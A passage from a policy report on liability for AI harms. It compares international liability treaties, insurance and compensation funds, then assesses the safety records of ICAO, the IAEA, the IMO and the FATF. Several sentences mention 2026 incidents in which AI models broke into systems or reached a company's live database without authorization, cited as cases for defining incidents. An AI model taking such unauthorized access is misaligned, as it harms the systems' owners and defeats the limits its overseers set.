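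Legal scholars, including Anne Daniel in 2003 and Noah Sachs in 2008, have examined why states spend years negotiating such treaties and then neglect them. A common explanation is that many of them cover too much. The Lugano Convention covered chemical production, waste disposal, work with genetically modified organisms and many other activities, and it did not cap liability. Insurers can estimate the cost of a tanker spill much more easily than the cost of every dangerous activity in a country.

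Another explanation is that costs and benefits fall on different countries, as they would under the Basel Protocol. By contrast, many countries have both oil importers who would pay and coastlines that a spill could damage. The nuclear treaties also appealed to industry because they capped operators' liability and protected suppliers from lawsuits.

States may also prefer their own rules. The EU adopted its own directive on environmental damage in 2004, which gave its members less reason to join the Lugano Convention. American companies and victims already have the Oil Pollution Act.

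A disaster does not always persuade governments to ratify a liability treaty. The *Torrey Canyon* and Chernobyl accidents led to new treaties. The Kyiv Protocol also followed a disaster, a cyanide spill from a Romanian gold mine in 2000 that killed fish in Hungary and Serbia, but only Hungary ratified it.

States more readily ratify liability treaties that require less of them. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on damage from genetically modified organisms was adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2018, less than eight years later. It requires governments to make sure that someone responds to environmental damage, but largely leaves compensation for victims to national law. It therefore gives victims little certainty about which court will hear a claim or how much it will award.

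### What the safety agencies contributed

None of this legal certainty came from a safety agency's power to inspect or set technical standards. Governments adopted the Warsaw Convention on airline liability in 1929, 15 years before they agreed to create ICAO. States adopted liability rules for space without creating an international agency to inspect launches. IAEA inspectors and the officials who write the IMO's ship design rules cannot award compensation.

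The agencies did help create and maintain the treaties. States negotiated the Vienna Convention and the CSC through the IAEA, which also hosts meetings of the CSC's members and provides an online calculator for their contributions. In shipping, states adopted the oil treaties through the IMO. The oil funds are based in the IMO's building in London but are a separate organization, with their own assemblies, budget and staff of 26.

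ICAO's role in the Montreal Convention goes further, because the agency can raise the airlines' threshold without each country ratifying the change. The Paris Convention's members needed 18 years to bring their higher amounts into force, but they had agreed to a much larger increase. They multiplied the operator's minimum liability more than a hundredfold, while ICAO only adjusts for inflation. ICAO has this power only because the Montreal Convention grants it.

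National laws such as Price-Anderson and the Oil Pollution Act have also provided certainty, as have the contracts used in the vaccine scheme. They were quicker to set up than a treaty but had a narrower reach. Price-Anderson does not give a Canadian court's judgment any force in the United States, and the vaccine scheme covered only products supplied through one program. States have needed a treaty to bind the courts of many countries to the same rules, and an agency's support has not been enough to make them ratify one. The IMO promoted the HNS Convention for three decades before enough states joined it.

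## How an AI body could make liability clearer

An AI body could reduce some liability uncertainty without a new treaty. It could write standards that judges consult when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, and collect incident reports that help victims show what caused an injury. Such reports could help Tran's patient, whose kidneys failed after a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, show that the chatbot's advice caused the harm. A liability convention like those for oil spills and nuclear accidents would reduce uncertainty more, but only in countries that ratified it.

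| Question | Standards | Incident reports | Liability convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Divide duties between developer and deployer | Suggest where the error began | Names the company that pays |
| What must the patient prove? | Make carelessness easier to show | Help to show the cause | Only that the advice caused the injury |
| Which court and law? | No effect | No effect | Settles both among members |
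| Can anyone pay? | No effect | Help insurers set prices | Requires insurance and creates a fund |

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

American courts have few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, nevertheless argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. A judge with no precedent to follow would probably find a written standard from a respected body useful.

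An international standard could require companies that deploy medical chatbots to test them against a list of dangerous drug combinations, in the languages their patients speak. It could also require developers to publish their models' known weaknesses in medicine. If a deployer skipped a test, a patient harmed by the chatbot's advice could then point to that omission. The deployer and the developer would also each find it harder to argue that the other should have caught the error.

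Even if both companies had followed the standard, they could still lose in court. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning the evening before, but the tugs' radio receivers, which belonged to the captains, were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter.

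Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say that it had followed normal practice. Judge Learned Hand answered that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." The court held the owner liable for part of the loss. A federal statute on ships' radios did not affect the outcome because it covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. A chatbot company could similarly pass every required test for privacy and cybersecurity without checking its chatbot's advice on drugs.

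Modern courts treat standards in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance almost never settled a case, while noncompliance alone was rarely enough to lose one. American states disagree on whether a jury should hear evidence of compliance. Most let a manufacturer show that its product met safety regulations, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly excluded such evidence from product liability cases in late 2023, as Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* explains.

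A standard has more legal force once a legislature makes it compulsory. American courts commonly treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself, and EU courts will presume a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety rule. An international standard would therefore help the patient most if the patient's country wrote it into law.

A legislature could also make compliance a complete defense. Companies would then know how to avoid liability, but a patient injured by a compliant chatbot would get no compensation from the company. Companies would also have no legal reason to do more than the standard required, even after they discovered a danger it did not cover. That would be a serious weakness in a field where standards quickly become outdated and companies help write them.

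The framework that Guterres proposed at Bridgetown could also give courts this kind of evidence, because it includes basic transparency requirements and common approaches to testing, allAfrica reported.

### Using incident reports to find the cause

Proving that a company was careless does not prove that its carelessness caused the injury. Suppose hospitals in eight countries report to an international body that medical chatbots have recommended the same dangerous pair of drugs. If the chatbots come from different companies but use the same American model, the error probably began with the model's developer. If every report concerns one company's chatbot, that company probably introduced the error. A single hospital could not make this comparison, and a regulator in a small country might see only one case.

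Investigators could then test the explanation. They would put the patient's questions to the original model, to the deployer's version, and to that version without the deployer's written instructions. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they would ask each question many times. If the original model gave the dangerous advice in 30 percent of trials and the deployer's version in 31 percent, the deployer's changes made little difference.

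Anyone can download the model in Tran's example, so investigators could run this test without the developer's permission. With a closed model, they would need access to the exact version the chatbot used, which the developer may have replaced. A rule requiring companies to keep old versions and chat records for several years would therefore help claimants, even if the body never investigated a case itself.

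Lawsuits alone produce little of this knowledge. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) points out that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

#### Why aviation separates safety from blame

People who expect a lawsuit are careful about what they admit. Aviation deals with this through Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. Under Annex 13, accident investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and engineers can then describe their mistakes more freely, and airlines can correct a fault before any trial ends.

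Without that protection, companies may learn less from their failures, as has happened in cybersecurity. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had hired them, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less exposed to lawsuits, but it had learned less about preventing another attack.

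Governments and scientists are pressing AI developers to disclose more. On October 9, 2026, Trump's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility," Eastland reports. That month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026). Disclosure would help victims who do not know that a model entered their systems. But a developer that expects every report to lead to a lawsuit has a reason not to classify a borderline event as an incident.

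As a compromise, American aviation law bars parties to a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but lets them use the facts that its investigators recorded. English courts let claimants use more. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal admitted an entire official report on a fatal crash as evidence.

An AI body could give claimants the chat records, the model version and the test results, while keeping staff interviews and its investigators' opinions confidential. The patient might then lose the best available evidence of negligence, such as an engineer's admission in an interview that the company had known about the drug error for months. But that loss matters much less if the patient does not have to prove negligence.

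### A convention with insurance and a fund

Several proposals for AI borrow from nuclear liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would have a cap, and they would have to insure against it. In November 2025, Bengio called on governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance, according to a Financial Times article that Tran cites.

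Tran considers a broader combination of strict liability, channeling, pooled compensation and risk-sharing between countries. Under one possible model, private insurers would pay first, then national funds, then a group of states. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between the United States and China would make agreement difficult.

Trout's plan would not help the patient, because one case of kidney failure is not a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little reason to require insurance for small, frequent product accidents, which market pressure and lawsuits already give companies an incentive to prevent. That argument is less convincing for patients who cannot tell good medical advice from bad and live far from the developer's courts.

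To help patients harmed by a chatbot's advice, a convention would have to cover ordinary injuries. A patient would then go to a court or claims office in their own country and show that the chatbot had recommended drugs that damaged their kidneys. One company's insurer would pay, and a fund would cover any shortfall. Whether the error came from the training data or the deployer's instructions would matter only afterwards, when the companies divided the cost.

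#### Which company should pay

Nuclear channeling works partly because the company that runs a plant both controls the danger and can get large amounts of insurance. In AI, there may be no single company that does both.

| Who pays the victim | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Within reach of the local courts; chose to offer the service | May be too small to pay |
| Developer | Usually richer; knows most about the model | Cannot control changes that others make |
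| Fund alone | Pays even when nobody can find the responsible company | Weakens the companies' reason to be careful |

Trout places liability on the developer, arguing that it can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. The deployer can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and the developer's knowledge advantage grows. Under this rule, a victim of the 2026 intrusions would claim from the developer whose model broke in and would not have to investigate whether Irregular, the testing firm, had left the connection open.

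It fits the medical chatbot less well, because the deployer chose the use, wrote the instructions and may have retrained the model. Tran warns that small downstream companies may be unable to bear the risk, and that finding the right party in such a scattered industry may be close to "practically infeasible." Compulsory insurance would solve much of this problem. A health regulator could keep a medical chatbot off the market until its deployer had insurance, and a harmed patient would claim from the insurer.

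The insurer could then recover money from the developer if the original model was at fault. Nuclear treaties mostly rule out such claims against suppliers, but allowing them for AI would give the developer a reason to correct its model. The dispute might still end up in a California court, though an insurer can afford a lawsuit there more easily than a patient with kidney failure can.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer may earn nothing from a copy and cannot stop a user from removing the model's safeguards. If the developer were strictly liable for every copy indefinitely, it might stop releasing models, and the Southeast Asian company would lose the free model it built its business on. If nobody were liable, a victim of an anonymous user would get no compensation.

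A convention could avoid both results by treating commercial and anonymous uses differently. A company that sells a service built on an open-weight model would be liable for that service, as it would be with any other model. The fund would pay for harm caused by an untraceable user, as the oil fund did after the barge spill off Tobago. Developers could contribute to that fund when they release a model, although somebody would have to estimate the risk from copies that might circulate for years.

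#### What counts as an AI incident

Oil and radiation leave physical traces, but AI's part in an injury can be hard to isolate. If a doctor writes a prescription based on a chatbot's advice without checking it, and the patient is injured, a convention has to specify whether that is an AI incident, a medical error or both. Tran expects states to argue about this definition and about how much cover each level of severity should require.

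Trout suggests defining critical occurrences by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), and who or what is harmed (such as critical infrastructure). A court can measure a loss fairly easily, but it would have more trouble deciding whether an event "easily could have" caused a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic's models reached a company's live database without causing a disaster, and experts could reasonably disagree about how close the models came to causing one.

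Near misses matter a great deal for safety but rarely cause large losses. An AI body could therefore use a wide definition for reporting and a narrower one for compensation. The narrower definition might begin with physical injuries from medical advice and damage from unauthorized access to computers. This would avoid the breadth that may have discouraged states from ratifying the Lugano Convention.

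#### Who pays into the fund

Private insurance cannot cover the largest losses. Trout estimated in 2025 that even companies with several very large policies had less than $20 billion of cover in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have survived an additional $20 billion liability at the time, but smaller developers probably could not. There are several ways to find more money:

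- An industry pool. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers for the United States: compulsory private insurance, a pool shared by the industry, and federal reinsurance.
- Joint liability. A plan in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and they might set up shared insurance, as many large American law firms have done, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).
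- Catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put money into a separate legal entity in return for regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release the money and the investors would lose it. The money would be there even if the developer went bankrupt.
- Public money. A government could act as insurer of last resort and limit its own exposure by collecting contributions from industry in advance, as Trout (2024) argues in separate work.

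Public money is the most controversial source of funding because taxpayers could bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds wide support among scholars for no-fault compensation, but much less for schemes that governments finance entirely. An exception might be when a government itself deploys the AI or develops it jointly with a company. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that in September 2026 Bessent ruled out making the US government a "liability shield" for AI companies. His position makes US support for a capped, publicly backed scheme less likely, but it does not rule out a fund that the companies finance.

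Tran warns that compulsory minimum cover as high as that in the nuclear treaties could exclude poorer countries. A convention could instead require billions in cover from a frontier developer and far less from a local chatbot company, with the fund making up the difference.

Europe's experience suggests that negotiations would be slow, and states with no common parliament or court would have even more to settle than EU members. The argument in Europe continued even after the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament say the incidents of 2026 exposed gaps in the law, while the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act is sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

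Some of this could begin without ratification. As in the vaccine scheme, developers and participating governments could sign contracts under which a fund pays injured patients without proof of fault. A developer could also make insurance a condition of its commercial license. These contracts would bind only those who signed them, and victims who had not waived their right to sue could still go to court.

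### How a liability cap can make AI less safe

Insurers and companies like caps because a cap tells them the most they could lose. But a cap can also make a worthwhile precaution unprofitable. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $40 million would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent. The company compares the cost with the reduction in its expected liability:

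| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| $1 billion cap | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

Under full liability, the company spends $40 million on the precaution to save $90 million. Under the cap, the precaution would save it only $9 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would not buy it. The rule is clear, but without the precaution the accident is ten times as likely, and if it happened, victims or governments would have to absorb $9 billion of the loss.

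Removing the cap does not help if the company has only $1 billion, because bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that the company pays nothing for any harm beyond that.

Trout's defense of caps starts from this fact. A cap set well above what the company could pay by itself, combined with compulsory insurance, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability for a company that would go bankrupt. In the example, the cap has to be high enough that 0.9 percent of it exceeds the cost of the precaution:

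$40 million / 0.009 ≈ $4.4 billion

If the liability cap is above that level, the precaution pays for itself, provided that the money to cover the liability exists and that whoever would have to pay it influences the decision to take the precaution.

#### Safety duties

The simplest remedy is to require the precaution by law. Under the $1 billion cap, the company in the example gains $31 million by skipping it, so the expected penalty must exceed that. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than $62 million. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's frontier AI law, which requires companies to report their risks and safeguards, limits financial penalties to $1 million. The power to withdraw a license would be a much stronger threat, but a regulator would first have to know which precaution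 to require.

A convention could also remove the cap for any company that broke a safety duty. A company that skipped the precaution would then expect to pay $100 million, while taking it would cost $41 million, including the remaining capped liability. Victims could collect the capped amount without proving a violation and would need to prove one only to claim more. The Montreal Convention similarly divides compensation for air passengers into an amount that is certain and a further amount that the airline can contest.

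#### Premiums that depend on risk

Insurance can pay victims, but it can also weaken the incentive to be safe. If a developer pays the same premium whatever it does, taking precautions saves it no money, even with no cap. Trout thinks this problem is worst in compensation funds with a fixed levy, such as the American oil spill fund, which taxes each barrel. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund that took the same percentage of every developer's revenue would have the same problem.

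When insurers base premiums on risk, safer companies pay less. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers inspect power plants, and the insurer adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how businesses could similarly adopt better safeguards to reduce their premiums, until those safeguards became normal practice. For example, a medical chatbot company might pay less if its product checked every recommendation against a database of dangerous drug combinations.

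Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risk in a way that makes companies safer, and experience with cyber insurance partly supports them. AI changes quickly, and developers know far more about their models than insurers do. Trout accepts this but points out that nuclear insurers also began with very little data. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a company's operations would make a developer pay more as it took on more risk, although it would not reward the developer for taking a particular precaution. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, so the company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it did not fund the research.

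Whether an insurance requirement improves safety could depend on its details. Trout thinks a broad requirement with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers a requirement that applies only to a few frontier developers, demands at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbids insurance from a company's own subsidiary. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and would have governments threaten to force the insurance industry to provide cover if the developers did not form one.

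In the example, even with $2 billion of cover, a developer acting alone would not recover the cost of the $40 million precaution through lower premiums. An accurate premium would fall by only 0.9 percent of $2 billion, or $18 million. But suppose the precaution is safety research that five developers with the same risk could all use. A mutual that insured all five would save $90 million in expected claims, so it could afford to pay for the research itself.

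A mutual can also put pressure on its members. American nuclear utilities that belong to one must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects their plants. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. An international mutual for AI would need similar access to its members' systems. If American and Chinese developers both joined, each would have to admit inspectors from an insurer that its rivals partly owned.

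## What international safety bodies have done for safety

Aircraft crashes and large oil spills have become far rarer since the 1970s, while international bodies have written rules for both industries. This record makes the bodies attractive precedents for AI, but aircraft and ships also improved for other reasons, so the decline in accidents does not prove that the bodies made the difference. The results of the agencies for nuclear weapons and financial crime are even harder to judge, because much of what they try to prevent happens in secret.

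### Aviation

ICAO writes standards for licensing pilots, maintaining aircraft, running airports and controlling air traffic. National regulators put the standards into law and enforce them. A state may depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately if its rules or practices differ, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains.

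In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to this visibility rather than to sanctions. Many states neglect the duty, however. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* for 2022 to 2024, over 60 percent of audited states had an effective system for finding and reporting their differences, but a large minority did not. Four out of five had trouble publishing the significant differences in the official handbook that pilots and airlines use.

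Since 1999, ICAO has also audited its member states. The audits cover a government's laws, staff and procedures, and leave out airlines and airports, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the most recent audits, the auditors worked from a list of 790 questions, and a country's score was the share of applicable questions on which its answers satisfied them. If 700 questions applied and the auditors were satisfied on 483, the score would be

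483 / 700 = 69 percent

That was also the world average in 2025, ICAO reported in July 2026.

Among 159 states with comparable data, the average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. Governments improved their formal arrangements more than their response to problems. The score for qualified technical staff rose by almost 15 points, from a low base, while the score for resolving known safety issues rose by only two points, to 57 percent. About 40 percent of states still had no procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, against airlines that failed to fix a fault. Scores can also fall. In repeat audits, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.

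#### Did the audits reduce accidents?

The long-term trend somewhat supports the audits. MIT News' *Study* describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who calculated how many passengers boarded commercial flights for each passenger who died.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
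| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Flying became 3.7 times safer between the first and third periods, before the audits began, and six times safer between the third and fifth. The audits may have contributed to the faster improvement, but Barnett points to collision-avoidance systems, better training and the work of American agencies. These explanations overlap with ICAO's work, since its standards required airlines to adopt some of the new technology.

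ICAO makes a stronger case with a chart that compares actual fatal accidents with a projection. It made the projection by applying the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to the growing traffic of later years. There were far fewer accidents than projected, but the difference measures the audits' effect only if flying would have stopped getting safer without them, and it had been getting safer for decades. ICAO itself credits the audits only in combination with technology and other safety measures.

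Researchers have also compared countries. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reported that audit scores correlated with accident rates, but that countries with more air traffic also tended to score higher. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that countries complying with more of the standards had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their aviation industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in a paper of the same title, found the same link, but also found that fatality rates varied with a country's GDP and population. A rich country can afford both good inspectors and new aircraft, so a correlation between countries cannot show how much safer a particular country would become if ICAO audited it.

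There is better evidence that weak regulators contribute to accidents. Flight Safety Foundation cites an analysis by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, in which deficient government oversight was a factor in 33 percent of commercial accidents over five years. IATA also audits airlines. It reports that in 2025, airlines on its audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. Airlines that were already careful may be more willing to undergo an audit, so the audits probably explain only part of that difference.

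Better studies are difficult because crashes are rare. Flight Safety Foundation describes a review of 37 studies on safety management systems, the procedures companies use to find and control their own risks. Only 14 of the studies concerned rare, severe accidents, and only one was a randomized controlled trial. Annual death tolls also vary widely. Deaths on scheduled flights rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, ICAO (2025) reported. In 2025, when a single crash killed 260 people, deaths rose again to 387, although the number of fatal accidents fell from ten to four.

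#### Pressure from the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also enforces ICAO's standards from outside the organization. It assesses foreign regulators and puts each country in one of two categories, depending on whether the country oversees its airlines in accordance with those standards (FAA, *IASA Results Definitions*). If the FAA downgrades a country, that country's airlines cannot change their operations in the United States, and American partners must stop selling seats on their flights under shared flight numbers. Flight Safety Foundation quotes an American official who thought this program had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other.

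In 2015, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publicly flagged a serious safety concern in Thailand after an audit, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the country's safety rating later that year. Japan and South Korea had already restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

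Common standards have still not produced equal safety. Barnett and Reig Torra found that deaths per boarding from 2018 to 2022 were 36.5 times as high in the worst group of countries as in the best. A high audit score does not guarantee safety either. The United States scored above 90 percent in 2007, but the FAA later approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

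### Nuclear weapons

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Over a third of that budget pays for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. States declare their material, and inspectors count it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved it.

In 2023, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 11 days per site. In 2024, they carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, the IAEA reported. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, but some of these agreements allow very little inspection. The IAEA said in 2025 that it could no longer draw conclusions about states that still used an outdated protocol for countries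 with small amounts of nuclear material.

#### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons program, part of which was at the research center where that material was kept. They had little right to look beyond what Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers, and its inspectors uncovered and dismantled the program. States then agreed on the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and information in countries that accept it. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi program. There was no such program, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

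Inspectors detected early that North Korea had made a false declaration about its plutonium, but they could not stop the government from developing a bomb. In 1992 they analyzed samples and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, expelled inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

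The IAEA's record in Iran is mixed. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA then investigated. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, inspectors had unusually close access and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, until the United States withdrew in 2018. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that several undeclared sites had been part of an organized nuclear program until the early 2000s. The agency took about two decades to reach that conclusion, partly because Iran had cleaned up some sites and barred experienced inspectors.

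Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost access. If a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect it within one month. On July 30, almost seven weeks after the attacks began, the agency had to remind Iran of that target (IAEA, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but still lacked full access, the director general told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025).

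#### What else could explain the small number of nuclear states?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states without such ambitions join more readily. This is evidence that the treaty and its inspections together discourage states from pursuing nuclear weapons, but it does not show how much of the effect is due to the inspections.

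Nuclear bombs are also expensive, and American security guarantees gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build them. The superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. One explanation in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, is that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

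### Nuclear reactor safety

The IAEA has far less authority over reactor safety. It writes safety standards, but states decide whether to adopt them, and its experts normally review a plant or a regulator only when the government invites them. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, states report on their reactors and question one another every three years, but a poor report carries no penalty. The agency also publishes an annual review of trends in nuclear safety, which it uses to set priorities for its safety work.

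Advice from an international body may not lead to prompt change. In 2007, IAEA experts reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested that the government clarify the regulator's role. The regulator stayed in that ministry until after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and Japan set up an independent regulator in 2012.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a convention that legally requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented. Reactor operators responded to Chernobyl by forming an association to inspect one another's plants. Major reactor accidents are so rare that researchers cannot separate the effects of IAEA advice, industry inspections, better designs and stricter national regulators.

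### Oil tankers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes rules on how shipowners build and operate ships. The flag state, where the owner registers the ship, must enforce them. Some flag states compete for registrations and enforce the rules badly, so the countries whose ports the ship visits can also inspect it and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* polluted the coast of Brittany in 1978, European governments began to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of 1982.

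ITOPF, an organization that shipowners and their insurers fund to advise on spills, has counted tanker spills since 1970. Its figures show a long decline:

| Decade | Spills over 7 tonnes, per year | Oil lost in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 79 | 3.2 million tonnes |
| 1980s | 45 | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 1990s | 36 | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 2000s | 18 | 196,000 tonnes |
| 2010s | 6 | 164,000 tonnes |

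A fall in oil shipments explains part of the improvement in the early 1980s. But shipments later grew well beyond their earlier peak, and spills kept falling. As in aviation, one accident can make up most of the total. The *Sanchi*, which burned and sank in the East China Sea in 2018, accounts for about two-thirds of the oil lost in the 2010s.

The best-known rule requires tankers to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull does not immediately release the cargo. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) examined accidents in American waters and estimated that double hulls reduced spill size by an average of 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. This is unusually direct evidence that a particular safety rule worked.

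The IMO deserves only part of the credit. The United States acted first: after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress required double hulls for tankers that used American ports. The IMO adopted a worldwide rule in 1992, and after two more large spills off France and Spain, European pressure led it to phase out single-hull tankers faster. A few powerful importers wanted these rules, and the IMO extended them to the whole world fleet. No single importer could have imposed them on ships that never visited its ports.

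Double hulls also cannot explain the fall in spills between the 1970s and the 1980s. IMO rules from the 1970s probably helped, such as those on filling cargo tanks with inert gas to prevent explosions. Better navigation and separate shipping lanes probably helped too. Since 1993, oil companies have also shared inspection reports on the tankers they might hire. Owners became liable for more of the damage over the same period.

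Port inspections measurably improve the condition of ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspections and estimated that a ship had 63 percent fewer faults at its next inspection. Faults are easier to count than accidents, but some have little to do with the risk of a spill. Owners can also avoid strict ports, as many owners of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil do.

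### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty and a small staff, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well they work. The task force publishes a "gray list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under close monitoring, and a "black list" of the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

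Banks around the world check customers from a listed country more carefully or stop serving them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country joined the gray list. Other research found smaller effects. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that gray-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer international payments, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general fall in bank flows to countries on an earlier blacklist. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries often join the list when they already have political or economic problems.

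Governments respond to the lists by changing their laws. Julia Morse (2019), a political scientist, found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. The task force reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but acknowledged that many of them were not using those laws effectively.

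The evidence on crime itself is much weaker. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of laundered money. Ronald Pol (2020) put the effect of the whole anti-money-laundering system on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. Both figures are rough, since nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and neither includes crimes the rules deterred.

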